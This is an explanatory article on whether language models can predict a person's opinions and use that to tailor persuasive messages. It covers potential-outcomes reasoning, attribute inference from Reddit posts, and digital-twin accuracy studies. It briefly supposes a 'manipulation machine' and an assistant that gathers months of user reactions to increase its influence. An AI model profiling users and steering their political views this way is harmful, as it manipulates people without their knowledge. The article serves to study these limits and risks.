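# Predicting a person's opinions and knowing how to change them

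## Predicting an opinion and changing it are different tasks

Personalised persuasion means fitting a message's content to what the sender knows about the recipient. In politics and advertising it is often called microtargeting. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have revived interest in it because one system can now both infer a good deal about someone from their writing and compose a new message for each reader. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) describes matching messages to psychological profiles as a strategy that many consider among the most effective. Other researchers doubt that it works so well, and much of the disagreement is about whether knowing what a person thinks helps anyone know what would change their mind.

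Anna, an invented example, is a 28-year-old liberal who is not religious and has a college degree. The University of Oxford (2024) used this profile in an announcement of research on political messaging, as an example of someone who might get a very different message than a religious, conservative man of 61 who only finished high school. A researcher asks Anna how far she favours a flat tax, under which everyone who makes more than $50,000 a year pays the same percentage of income. She answers 25 on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model given only her profile had predicted 25. This prediction requires little more than the pattern that American liberals like flat taxes less than conservatives do.

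Suppose the model's task is now to make Anna like the flat tax more. Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, describes an experiment with a newspaper opinion piece in which the Republican senator Rand Paul proposed a flat tax of 14.5%. Paul argued mainly from fairness, promised to close the loopholes that favour the rich and to balance the budget, and attacked the federal tax agency. The effect of these points on Anna would depend on why she answered 25. If she opposes the tax because she expects the rich to gain from it, the passage on loopholes might help. If she worries about deficits, the promise to balance the budget might. If she distrusts whatever a Republican senator proposes, the whole piece could fail. If she has hardly thought about taxes and gave the answer her friends would give, almost any decent argument would shift her. A correct prediction of 25 does not distinguish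 between these cases, so to choose a message, the model also has to predict how she would respond to each candidate.

### Two opinions, of which only one occurs

A *user model* is the information about one person that a system has inferred or been given and uses to predict that person. User models vary in detail. The first study in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gave the persuading model a participant's starting attitude on a scale from 0 to 100 and their written reasons for it. For the second study, the researchers trained models partly on conversations that also came with the participant's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, how confident they felt, and how much the issue mattered to them. A "digital twin" is more detailed still. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*,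 describe it as a language model that uses an archive of one person's earlier survey answers, interview transcripts and other personal information to predict how that person would respond. Such a *simulated respondent* is a user model that can answer questions.

Anna's *baseline opinion*, usually written Y(0), is the answer she gives without the persuasive message. Y(1) is the opinion she would hold after the message. The *message effect* is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). This difference is called the *individual effect* for one person, and its mean over a group is the *average effect*. If Anna would say 25 without the op-ed and 33 with it, the op-ed's effect on her is 8 percentage points on the 0-to-100 scale.

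*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. This matters for personalisation because researchers can compare a tailored message with either no message or a generic message that every recipient gets. Suppose the tailored and generic messages would each move Anna by 8 points. The tailored message then has an effect of 8 points compared with no message, but no effect compared with the generic one. Only the comparison with the generic message isolates what the user model contributed.

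Y(0) and Y(1) belong to the same person at the same time, but Anna either reads the op-ed or she does not. If she reads it, nobody will see what she would have answered that afternoon without it. For any one unit, the effect is the difference between two values, and only one of them can occur. Holland named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference."

Asking Anna for her opinion before and after she reads the op-ed measures its effect only under two assumptions. Suppose she says 25 on Monday, reads the op-ed on Tuesday and then says 33. The 8-point difference equals the effect if, without the op-ed, she would have said 25 again on Tuesday, which Holland calls temporal stability, and if Monday's question did not alter her response to the op-ed, which he calls causal transience. With a light switch, both assumptions are so plausible that people make them without noticing. Someone who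 flicks the switch and sees the lamp come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. As Holland remarks, they would lose that confidence if the lamp had been going on and off by itself all evening. Both assumptions can fail for opinions. People do not always repeat their own answers, and a person who has just put a number to her view may start to think about it or want to stand by it.

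Another way around the problem is to find a second person just like Anna and give the op-ed to only one of them. This assumes that the two would have answered alike in either condition, which no observation can establish. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) proposes a computational version that uses digital twins to simulate each person both with and without the treatment and takes the difference. Researchers can compare the simulated answer for the condition that actually occurred with the person's real answer. To trust the other simulated answer, they must also assume that the simulator works about as well where they cannot check it, and Laudy states that the fundamental problem remains.

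### How an experiment recovers the average

The situation is much better for groups. Suppose Anna is in a group of four with Beth, who shares her profile and answer, and Carl and Dan, who are conservatives. All the numbers are invented.

| Person | Y(0), without the op-ed | Y(1), with the op-ed | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Beth | 25 | 41 | 16 |
| Carl | 70 | 74 | 4 |
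| Dan | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| Average | 45 | 51 | 6 |

Researchers never see the complete table. Each person's row is missing either the first or the second number, so the entire last column is missing too.

Suppose first that people choose what they read, and that only Carl and Dan, who already like the flat tax, read the op-ed. Readers then average 69 and non-readers 25. The op-ed caused 4 points of that 44-point gap, and the other 40 are disagreement that existed before anyone read it. Holland calls a raw gap like this the "prima facie causal effect", and it can be misleading, as it is here.

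Randomisation removes the bias. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the mean over the group. The left side requires both opinions of every person. The right side requires only two means, and different people can supply them, provided that the people who read the op-ed are not special in any way that bears on their answers. A lottery secures this. There are six ways to pick two readers out of four people. Depending on the draw, the readers' mean minus the non-readers' mean comes out anywhere between −32 and 44, but over the six equally likely draws it averages exactly 6, which is the true average effect. One draw among four people is worth very little. Among thousands, the accidents of the draw largely cancel, and the experimenter gets a good estimate without having seen a single individual effect.

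That estimate may still be useless for Anna. Nobody in the table has the average effect of 6, and Holland points out that when effects vary a lot, the average may be irrelevant to the particular unit someone cares about, "no matter how carefully we estimate it". Estimating separate averages for subgroups would show that the op-ed does not affect everybody equally, since the average effect is 8 for the two liberals and 4 for the two conservatives. But we still couldn't tell from these averages that Anna is immovable and Beth very movable, because the two women have the same profile and baseline opinion. *Effect variation* means differences in individual effects, either between people or between messages for the same person.

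### From a person's words to a changed mind

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) illustrate the distinction in *Prediction Policy Problems* with two decisions about rain. One person sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella, while another faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. The first needs only a forecast, because umbrellas do not affect the weather. The second needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which no forecast, however accurate, can establish. Similarly, a pollster who wants to know how many people favour a flat tax needs only a prediction, but a persuader needs to know what would change their minds. The two tasks are easy to confuse. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022) observe in *Causal Classification* that practitioners who want to find the people an advertisement would influence often instead predict who will buy.

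A system that uses what it knows about Anna to persuade her has to get several steps right. It starts from text, such as her posts or her chats with an assistant. From the text it infers a profile, and from the profile it forecasts her answer to the flat-tax question, which is Y(0). Models do this fairly well. The system then has to forecast how her answer would change after a given message. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) calls this task persuasiveness prediction and builds a system that retrieves records from a user's history, condenses them into a profile, and predicts whether a candidate message would change the user's view. After forecasting Anna's reaction to several messages, the system chooses one. Finally, Anna has to read it, and her opinion has to change.

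Success at one step does not guarantee success at a later one. As Anna and Beth illustrate, it is possible to forecast Y(0) perfectly and still know nothing about Y(1). Forecasting reactions correctly helps only if one of the candidate messages suits Anna better than the generic one. Even the best available message may fail because she skims it or does not trust the source. So when a test of personalisation finds only a small gain over a generic message, the problem could be at almost any step.

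### Three explanations for a small gain

One explanation is that the user model lacks knowledge of how messages affect people. On this view, people do differ in what persuades them, but the model holds facts about who they are and what they think, which are poor guides to how they would react. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* assumes such differences, calling persuasion "inherently personalized" and noting that the same argument may persuade one user but not another. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) leave room for this explanation in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, where they say that a test with one model and one way of prompting might give a lower bound on what AI microtargeting can do. Knowledge of effects could be scarce because it is hard to collect in politics. The researcher David Rand told MIT News that a company selling goods online learns whether its targets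 bought them and can keep adjusting, while reliable information about political attitudes and votes is much harder to get. If missing knowledge is the obstacle, the gain from personalization should grow once a system has data on how people reacted to earlier messages, and a longer list of their traits should help far less.

It is also possible that a message's effect varies little from person to person. Coppock argues for a version of this, which he calls "persuasion in parallel". He pictures each group's opinion as a line on a graph that rises as the group receives more favourable information. The lines start at very different heights because the groups disagree, but they have about the same slope because information moves the groups in the same direction and by similar amounts. Predicting baseline opinions then means predicting the heights, and a persuader who knew the common slope would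 gain nothing from knowing more about each group's slope. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that microtargeting assumes people respond differently to the same input, and that earlier literature has disputed this. If effects vary this little, even a perfect user model would add little, and the message that works best on average would be close to the best for nearly everyone.

Tailoring a message to the person helps only if different people have different best messages, so that is the variation that matters for this explanation. Suppose Beth moves by 16 points whatever message she gets and Anna never moves at all. Because the effects differ, a persuader could save effort by writing only to Beth, but would have no reason to tailor the text to her.

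The remaining explanation is that persuasion depends mainly on other things. Even if people differ in what would move them, and a model knows how, the size of the change may depend mostly on the quality of the argument, whether the reader pays attention to it, whether they trust its source, or how long the exchange lasts. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) suggests that the influence of language models may come from their generic messages rather than their ability to tailor. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) treats customisation as one hypothesised mechanism of attitude change and elaboration, the recipient's own active thinking about the issue, as another. If these other factors matter most, improving them should change opinions about as much without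 a profile of the reader as with one.

The three explanations come apart most clearly in what they predict for changes that an experimenter, or a developer, could make.

| If the main obstacle is | Data on a person's past reactions | A better generic message | More attention, trust or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of effects | Raise the gain from tailoring | Helps, but tailoring could still add to it | Helps, but does not show which message suits whom |
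| Little effect variation | Add almost nothing | Helps nearly everyone by a similar amount | Helps, with or without tailoring |
| Other limits on persuasion | Add little while those limits remain | Helps if weak arguments were the limit | Helps if one of these was the limit, with or without a profile |

All three could be partly true, and the mix may differ between a tax question and a question about someone's own health. A small gain in a single experiment is consistent with any row of the table.

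The answer affects how much social influence a very capable AI could gain from knowing people well. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) describes the fear of a "manipulation machine" that infers personality from the text people consume and targets each person's vulnerabilities without human input. If such a machine lacks knowledge of how messages affect people, its influence should grow as it sees more of their reactions. An assistant that talks with the same users for months is well placed to collect those reactions, so limits on what it may remember about users would protect them. If people vary little in what persuades them, the same limits would protect hardly anyone, because the machine could do nearly as well by sending everyone the best generic argument. Greater intelligence would then mean better arguments. If attention and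 trust limit persuasion, a system that a large audience already trusts could be more influential than a more intelligent one that knows each of its readers intimately.

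## From a person's text to a forecast of their answers

Researchers have measured how well models infer a profile from a person's text and how well they predict a person's answers from a profile, but they have mostly tested the two steps on different people and with different measures. The choice of measure matters because a forecast that is right 73% of the time can be impressive or nearly worthless, depending on how often a simple guess would be right.

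### Guessing who someone is from their posts

Attribute inference takes little preparation. Someone pastes a person's posts into a prompt with fixed instructions and asks the model for ranked guesses about attributes such as age or city, with a reason for each. The reasons show which clues the model used. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a commenter complains about always getting stuck waiting for a hook turn at an intersection on the way to work. GPT-4 answered Melbourne because hook turns are particularly common there.

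The same researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the profiles and labelled up to eight attributes for each: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They also recorded how sure they were of each label. Then they gave the comments to nine models and compared the guesses with the labels they had been at least "quite certain" of. GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that matched the label in 85.5% of cases and a match among its top three guesses in 95.2%. It was most accurate on sex (98%) and least accurate on income (62.5%, from only 40 labels). After a commercial anonymisation tool had removed places, names, dates and numbers from the comments, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. People apparently reveal much about themselves through their slang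 and the things they take for granted.

These results are three years old, and the models are several generations behind. The results also measure only agreement with human annotators. Nobody asked the Reddit users their age or income, so a model that made the same mistake as the annotator counted as correct. The test covers only attributes that an attentive reader could infer. After the researchers dropped their uncertain labels, 1,066 remained, or about two of the eight attributes per profile. The 85% therefore means that GPT-4 finds most of what a patient human annotator finds, at roughly a hundredth of the cost, not that it would get seven of Anna's eight attributes right.

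Anna's politics are more useful than her place of birth for forecasting her view of a flat tax. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell Republicans from Democrats. The researchers used 3,511 users of the website Debate.org who had stated their party in their profiles. For Reddit, they inferred party from forum membership, sampling 1,000 users from a conservative forum and 1,000 from a Democratic one and leaving out anyone whose comments other members had voted down on average. They gathered up to 100 recent comments from each Reddit user, discarded those from the two partisan forums, and joined whatever a user had posted in any other forum into one text. GPT-4o read each text separately and returned a party and a confidence from 1 to 5.

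A single text reveals little about its author's party. When GPT-4o guessed Reddit users' parties from single texts that were not about politics, it scored 0.606 on macro F1, which averages performance on the two parties. Coin tossing would score about 0.5 here. The score rose to 0.799 when Lee and colleagues combined all of a user's non-political texts and kept only the guesses with the highest confidence.

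A simple calculation shows why pooling can help so much. Suppose a model guesses the author's party correctly from each text with probability 0.6, and that its errors on different texts are independent. A majority vote over three texts is then right 65% of the time, and a vote over 25 texts is right 85% of the time. The real gain is smaller because errors on texts by the same author are not independent. For example, a Democrat who hunts and drives a pickup truck will mislead the model repeatedly. Users on Debate.org had written fewer texts, about six each against 23 on Reddit, which may be why pooling raised the score there only from 0.619 to 0.685.

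The model's confidence helps separate texts that reveal a person's party from texts that say little about it. Suppose the model reads four of Anna's texts. It guesses Republican for three of them, on running, cooking and cars, with confidence 1, 1 and 2, and Democrat for the fourth, on the cost of insulin, with confidence 5. A simple majority would classify her as a Republican. Weighting each guess by its confidence gives a Republican share of only 4/9, which would classify her as a Democrat. Using only the most confident guess would do the same. Both methods work only if confidence tracks accuracy, as it did here. GPT-4o was at about chance on the texts it was least confident about and scored above 0.8 on those it was most confident about.

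A person's party is easier to predict from what they write about some subjects than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 from people's arguments about religion and 0.698 from those about science, but did much worse with sport, music and fashion. The words that pointed to a person's party included obvious ones like "abortion", but also "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". These results all come from people who had picked a side and were willing to show it, and Lee and colleagues warn that they may not apply to the wider population. The model also couldn't answer that someone belonged to neither party.

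A profile can also consist of sentences instead of categories. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that extracts facts from a person's ChatGPT history, derives hypotheses from them, and assigns each hypothesis a confidence. For example, the tool could infer from a request to polish a sick-leave note that the user may feel pressure to work while ill. The researchers showed 18 regular ChatGPT users hypotheses about themselves, and some of the discomfort participants reported came from claims they thought were wrong or distorted. The study focused on people's reactions and reports no accuracy rate, but it shows what kind of user model an assistant could build from ordinary conversations.

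### Answering as one particular person

The most thorough test of the next step is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024). The figures here come from the November 2026 version, for which the researchers redid the study with a newer model. They recruited 1,052 US adults, and an AI interviewer talked with each for about two hours. It asked first for their life story, then about work, health, money, religion and politics, with follow-up questions that depended on their answers. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. They also took part in five experiments, used to test whether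 simulations reproduce average effects. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To simulate a participant, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, material about that person and told it to answer survey questions as the person would. They compared five kinds of material: a few demographic facts, a short self-description, the person's other survey answers, the interview transcript, and the survey answers and transcript together. They counted a forecast as correct only if it named the exact option the person had chosen.

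A test like this can easily be spoiled if the material given to the model contains the answer. Park and colleagues removed whichever questions the model was answering from that material. They also checked all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates and dropped 27 survey questions, leaving 150. They kept related questions, however. For example, when the model forecast whether someone thinks sex before marriage is wrong, the material still included that person's answer about sex between teenagers of 14 to 16.

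The results for the GSS are below. The last two columns are simple arithmetic on the first.

| Forecast based on | Exactly right | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the way from commonest answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% | 0.44 | – |
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
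| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

The demographic facts were ideology, party, race, gender and age. These are close to what attribute inference tries to extract from someone's posts, but here they came from the participants themselves, without any errors. Using them improved on giving everyone the most common answer by about one percentage point. When the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions, it still reached only 62.2% with demographic facts, compared with 75.2% with the interview and survey answers. So the small gain wasn't simply due to the first model using the facts poorly; the facts themselves hold little information about most of the 150 questions. They would do better on a strongly partisan question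 like the flat tax, which the average doesn't show.

Knowing what the person has said about other things helps. By the researchers' count, the transcript contains the answer to about one survey question in ten, even though the interviewer had asked about something else. For roughly another four in ten, the transcript gives the model evidence to reason from. For example, a participant who mentions being in full-time education probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model presumably has to rely on general impressions of the person and on what most people say.

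Part of the two-hour interview is enough to get most of this benefit. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, leaving about 1,300 words, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy even less, so the facts matter more than the manner of speaking. But a paragraph in which participants described themselves as they might to a stranger was no better than demographics (59.7%). A self-description covers few of the dozens of possible survey subjects that came up in the interview.

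None of these studies predicted survey answers from ordinary posts. Staab's and Lee's teams stopped at attributes, while Park's team began with an interview designed to cover a person's life. A long history of chats with an assistant may be more like the interview than like a list of attributes, but this is a guess.

### What the 85% was a percentage of

People often quote the 2024 version of Park's study for the claim that its simulations were 85% accurate. Peng, Gui and colleagues explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) that this number was a ratio. The simulations got 85% as many answers right as the participants did when they answered the same questions a second time. Retest agreement was around 80%, so the simulations got about 68% of answers right.

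The reason for dividing is sound. People do not always repeat themselves, even over two weeks, in which few of their attitudes should change. They misread a question, hesitate between "agree" and "strongly agree", or have no settled view and pick something. No forecast can anticipate accidents of this kind, so it would be unfair to expect 100%. *Retest agreement*, the share of questions on which people give the same answer twice, is a natural standard:

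normalised accuracy = accuracy of the forecast ÷ retest agreement

For the new figures, this ratio is 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or 0.92. With the overlapping questions removed, GPT-4o, the model used in the earlier analysis, reaches 0.83 from the interview alone.

The ratio is easy to misread because someone who knows nothing about Anna can get a normalised accuracy of 0.75 by giving the most common answer to every question. An "85% accurate" simulation is therefore less than halfway from that baseline to matching her own consistency. The last column of the table measures from this more sensible baseline. The best simulation without special training, with a normalised accuracy of 92%, covers two thirds of the distance, which is still a good result.

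Retest agreement is not an upper limit on accuracy either. Suppose Anna wavers on a question and says yes on four days out of five, at random. The chance that she gives the same answer on two occasions is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, because only one of the two answers being compared wavers. A simulation with a ratio of 1 may therefore still have room to improve, and that room is somewhat larger than the table suggests.

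Some of the researchers also have a financial interest in the technology. Three founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour. Another holds equity in Simile, and a fifth co-founded a different simulation company. They disclose this and note that they designed the study and collected the data before either company existed. They registered the core comparisons in advance, but not the best-performing condition, interview plus survey, which they added later.

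### Close to everyone, poor at telling them apart

Peng and colleagues reached a much less favorable result with a different design. They used a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered over 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or to apply for a particular job. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's complete earlier answers and had it forecast the new ones.

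Accuracy here measures how close the forecast is to the person's answer, whereas Park and colleagues required an exact match. It equals 1 minus the average distance between forecast and answer, as a share of the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin says 6, the score is 0.833.

| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
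| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629 because the scale has two ends, which limits how far off an answer can be. If the true answer is in the middle, for example, a random point misses it by a quarter of the scale's length on average. The score with full knowledge of 500 answers is only 0.119 higher, and the model gets most of that gain without any information about the person. Giving it 500 answers instead of 14 facts added 0.002, which could easily be chance.

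The correlation column shows how well the twins rank people against each other on a given question, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). At 0.2, their ranking is barely better than chance. If answers and forecasts followed bell curves, the twins would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

Forecasts can be fairly accurate and still be bad at telling people apart, because accuracy depends both on knowing roughly where people's answers lie and on knowing how each person differs from the rest. In the flat-tax example, Anna and Beth each answered 25, Carl 70 and Dan 60. One forecaster predicts the average, 45, for all four. Her errors are 20, 20, 25 and 15, which average 20, so her accuracy is 0.80. But because her forecasts are all the same, they contain no information about who likes the tax more. Another forecaster predicts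 45 for the two women, 90 for Carl and 80 for Dan. He is 20 points too high every time, so his accuracy is also 0.80, but his forecasts have a perfect correlation of 1 with the real answers. On questions where most people answer alike, knowing roughly where the answers lie is nearly enough to get a high accuracy score.

A question in Peng's data about feeling a lack of control showed a similar pattern. Using the full set of earlier answers instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. So the rich profile does add information that barely shows up in the accuracy figure, although it did not add much on average over all outcomes. On 154 of 164 outcomes, the twins' answers also varied less than people's did, and they were closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.

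The correlation matters more than the other figure to anyone who wants to tailor a message, because a persuader who can only predict what people in general say has no basis for treating Anna differently from Carl.

### Why the two studies look so different

Part of the contrast comes from how each team calculates correlations. Peng and colleagues calculate them across people for one question, while Park and colleagues calculate them across one person's answers to a set of questions, such as their scores on five personality traits. A high correlation is much easier to get the second way, because people have a lot in common. Most describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a forecast based only on that fact will follow the highs and lows of nearly anyone's profile. In Park's data, forecasts from demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73 with people's personality profiles, but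 their average error was no smaller than that of predicting the sample average for everyone.

Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both kinds of correlation on the same forecasts in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. They tested several other models on the dataset Peng's team had used to build its twins, and found accuracies between 68% and 72%. Correlations within each person's answers were medium to large. Correlations between people on a single question were mostly below 0.30, and were no better than random for about half of the tasks. A second dataset, from a study of Americans during the pandemic, showed the same gap between the two measures.

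The disagreement goes beyond measurement to whether the simulations resemble the person or merely a generic respondent. Park and colleagues compared their simulations with both. Simulations given demographic facts matched the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time and matched the person's own answers 61% of the time. With interview and survey answers, they matched the generic model 64% of the time and the person 73%. Peng's twins failed a similar check even when given 500 answers.

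A better model does not seem to explain this. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and never got the average correlation above 0.232. In Park's study, switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised accuracy from 68.3% to 72.8% with the interview and survey, and from 56.2% to 60.4% with demographic facts alone. The richer profile's advantage stayed at about 12 points, so the newer model predicted answers better overall but gained hardly any more from detailed information about the person.

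A more plausible explanation is that Peng's questions were further from the profile than Park's. Park's simulations forecast answers to a standard survey from other answers to the same survey and from an interview on many of the same themes. Peng's twins forecast responses to new material that had little to do with their profiles. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) supports this explanation. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. They calculated correlations between people, as Peng and colleagues do, and still reached 0.59 with their best set-up. Adding questions to the profile helped, but with diminishing returns. Zhang and Ma also found, when forecasting personality, that a small set of relevant questions did almost as well as the full set. No one has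 yet forecast the same answers from near and distant profiles for the same people across all these domains, so the explanation is likely but unproven.

### Which answers a profile helps to forecast

Forecasts clearly failed for choices with money at stake. Park's participants played five short economic games, in which they divided a sum with another player, decided how far to trust someone, or chose how much to pay into a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, forecasts from demographic facts were off by 0.27 on average. Forecasts with survey answers and a two-hour interview were off by 0.29, and predicting the average choice for everyone would have given 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21, so the choices were partly stable, but the interview did not help the model predict them.

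The simulations favoured the choices that earned the most money more than real people did, and richer profiles did not correct this. Training Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' choices lowered the error to 0.24, but the trained model achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal what people value and how they see themselves, but not how this affects their behaviour when money and reputation are at stake.

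Peng and colleagues found differences among survey-type questions too. Their twins ranked people better on personality, reasoning tasks and attitudes to technology than on politics. They also did worse on questions where one answer makes a better impression than another, since they tended to give the more respectable one. The political result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to target voters, but it only covers how well the twins ranked people on the political questions in those studies. A forecast on an old partisan issue could still be good.

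Forecasts are therefore good when a question concerns a person's circumstances or a long-held attitude and the model has seen what that person says about related matters. The model then picks the exact answer nearly as often as the person would repeat it. For personality traits, the best profile closes about half the gap in accuracy between a generic guess and the person's own consistency. When the question is about something new to the person, current twins mostly predict what people in general would say, with a slight adjustment for the individual, and for choices in economic games that adjustment doesn't help. Anna's answer on the flat tax is one of the easy cases, especially if the model knows what she thinks about taxes on the rich. Her reaction to an op-ed she has never read looks more like the questions on which the twins did badly.

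## Why an accurate forecast of answers can leave message effects unknown

A much better digital twin could predict almost perfectly what people say about the flat tax, whether or not they have read Paul's op-ed, and still give no information about which readers' opinions the op-ed changed. People differ from each other far more than a single message changes them, so a forecast can get nearly all of its accuracy from differences that existed before anyone read the op-ed.

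### A forecast that explains 99% and misses every effect

Take a large group whose baseline opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, which means roughly that a typical member is 30 points away from the group's average. The op-ed raises opinions by 5 points on average. Individual effects have a standard deviation of 3, so most people move by somewhere between 2 and 8 points, and how far they move has nothing to do with where they started. (These are invented numbers.)

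Each reader's later opinion is her baseline opinion plus her individual effect. When two quantities are independent, their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up:

Var[Y(1)] = Var[Y(0)] + Var[Y(1) − Y(0)] = 30² + 3² = 909

A forecaster who knows everyone's baseline opinion and adds 5 to each explains 900 of these 909 units, or 99%. But she predicts the same effect for everybody, so she can only guess which of two readers moved further.

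Her rival knows every individual effect exactly but knows nothing about baseline opinions. He explains only 9 units out of 909, about 1%, so he would score close to someone who knows nothing on any test of survey forecasting. A campaign should still hire him. If it can reach only half of the group, and the effects follow a bell curve, he can pick a half that will move by 7.4 points on average, compared with 5 for the half she picks or for a random half.

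Accuracy scores would hardly improve if she learned the effects too. Real answers also contain noise, and if its standard deviation is 10 points, the total variance is 1,009. Baseline opinions explain 89.2% of it, and adding the effects raises that to 90.1%. So a developer who trains a model to predict answers gains little accuracy by getting the effects right, and might not notice if a new version got them wrong.

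The example assumes that a message's effect on a person is independent of her baseline opinion, which is often false. Someone who already answers 95 has almost no room to move up, so her baseline opinion carries information about a message's effect on her. But to use that information, a persuader has to know how effects depend on baseline opinions, and can learn this only from data on effects.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

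A digital twin at least attempts to predict effects, as the difference between its answers as Anna with and without the op-ed. Whether the difference is any good depends on what kind of errors the twin makes. Hullman and colleagues set out a model of these errors by Perkowski (2025), in which the twin's forecast for person i is

Ŷᵢ(Z) = Yᵢ(Z) + ηᵢ + β_Z + ξᵢ(Z)

where Z is 1 with the message and 0 without it. The term ηᵢ is a bias that belongs to the person and is the same in both conditions. The term β_Z is a bias that belongs to the condition and is the same for all people. The last term, ξᵢ(Z), is noise that averages zero. Subtracting one forecast from the other gives

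Ŷᵢ(1) − Ŷᵢ(0) = [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)] + (β₁ − β₀) + [ξᵢ(1) − ξᵢ(0)]

and the personal bias has dropped out. Suppose the op-ed would raise Anna's answer from 25 to 33, and leave the noise aside for now.

| | Without the op-ed | With the op-ed | Effect | Average error of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 25 | 33 | 8 | – |
| Twin that is always 10 points too low | 15 | 23 | 8 | 10 |
| The same twin, plus a 6-point overreaction to the op-ed | 15 | 29 | 14 | 7 |

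The overreacting twin is closer to Anna's real opinions, so it would score higher than the other twin on any test of how accurately they predict those opinions. But its estimate of the message's effect is nearly double the true effect, while the other twin's estimate is exactly right.

For the average effect, Perkowski's model requires only that β₁ equals β₀, so that the twin does not favour one condition over the other. There is no particular reason to expect this of a language model, and simulated effects tend to be larger than real ones. Small errors also don't guarantee a small bias. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and others (2024) in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but estimates based on its labels had a bias of about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when errors are correlated with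 the variable that researchers want to compare. If a model is 2 points too high for everyone who read the op-ed and 2 points too low for everyone who did not, its average error is zero and its estimated effect is 4 points too large.

A persuader wants to know more than a message's average effect. If the twin overrates the op-ed's effect by the same 6 points for all readers, the persuader can still tell which readers it would move most. But he can't reliably choose between messages if the twin overrates some more than others. Suppose it overrates an argument about fairness by 6 points and one about the deficit by 1. It will then predict that the fairness argument would move Anna more, even if the deficit argument would actually move her by 4 points more.

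Perkowski also considers errors in which the person and the message interact. A twin might make liberals too resistant to a Republican senator and conservatives too receptive. If the two mistakes balance, the average effect is right even though every simulated individual effect is wrong. A language model could plausibly make this mistake. Hullman and colleagues describe research in which a model answering as a member of a group sounded more like what outsiders expect of the group than like its actual members. Errors of this kind are the most damaging for tailoring, because they distort what a persuader would want to learn from the twin, which is how different people respond to a message.

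Forecasts also contain noise, which averages out over thousands of people but not for Anna alone. Subtracting one forecast from another makes this worse, since the difference contains the noise of both. In the earlier example, the group's baseline opinions spread by 30 points and the effects by 3. If each forecast has independent noise of 5 points, the forecasts share 97% of their variance with people's real opinions, which would be an exceptionally good result by present standards. But the noise in the simulated effects is about 7 points, more than twice the spread of the true effects, and the correlation between simulated and true effects is only 0.39. Researchers could run the twin many times and average the results, which would remove random variation in its output but not an error about Anna that it repeats every time.

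### What a check against real answers can establish

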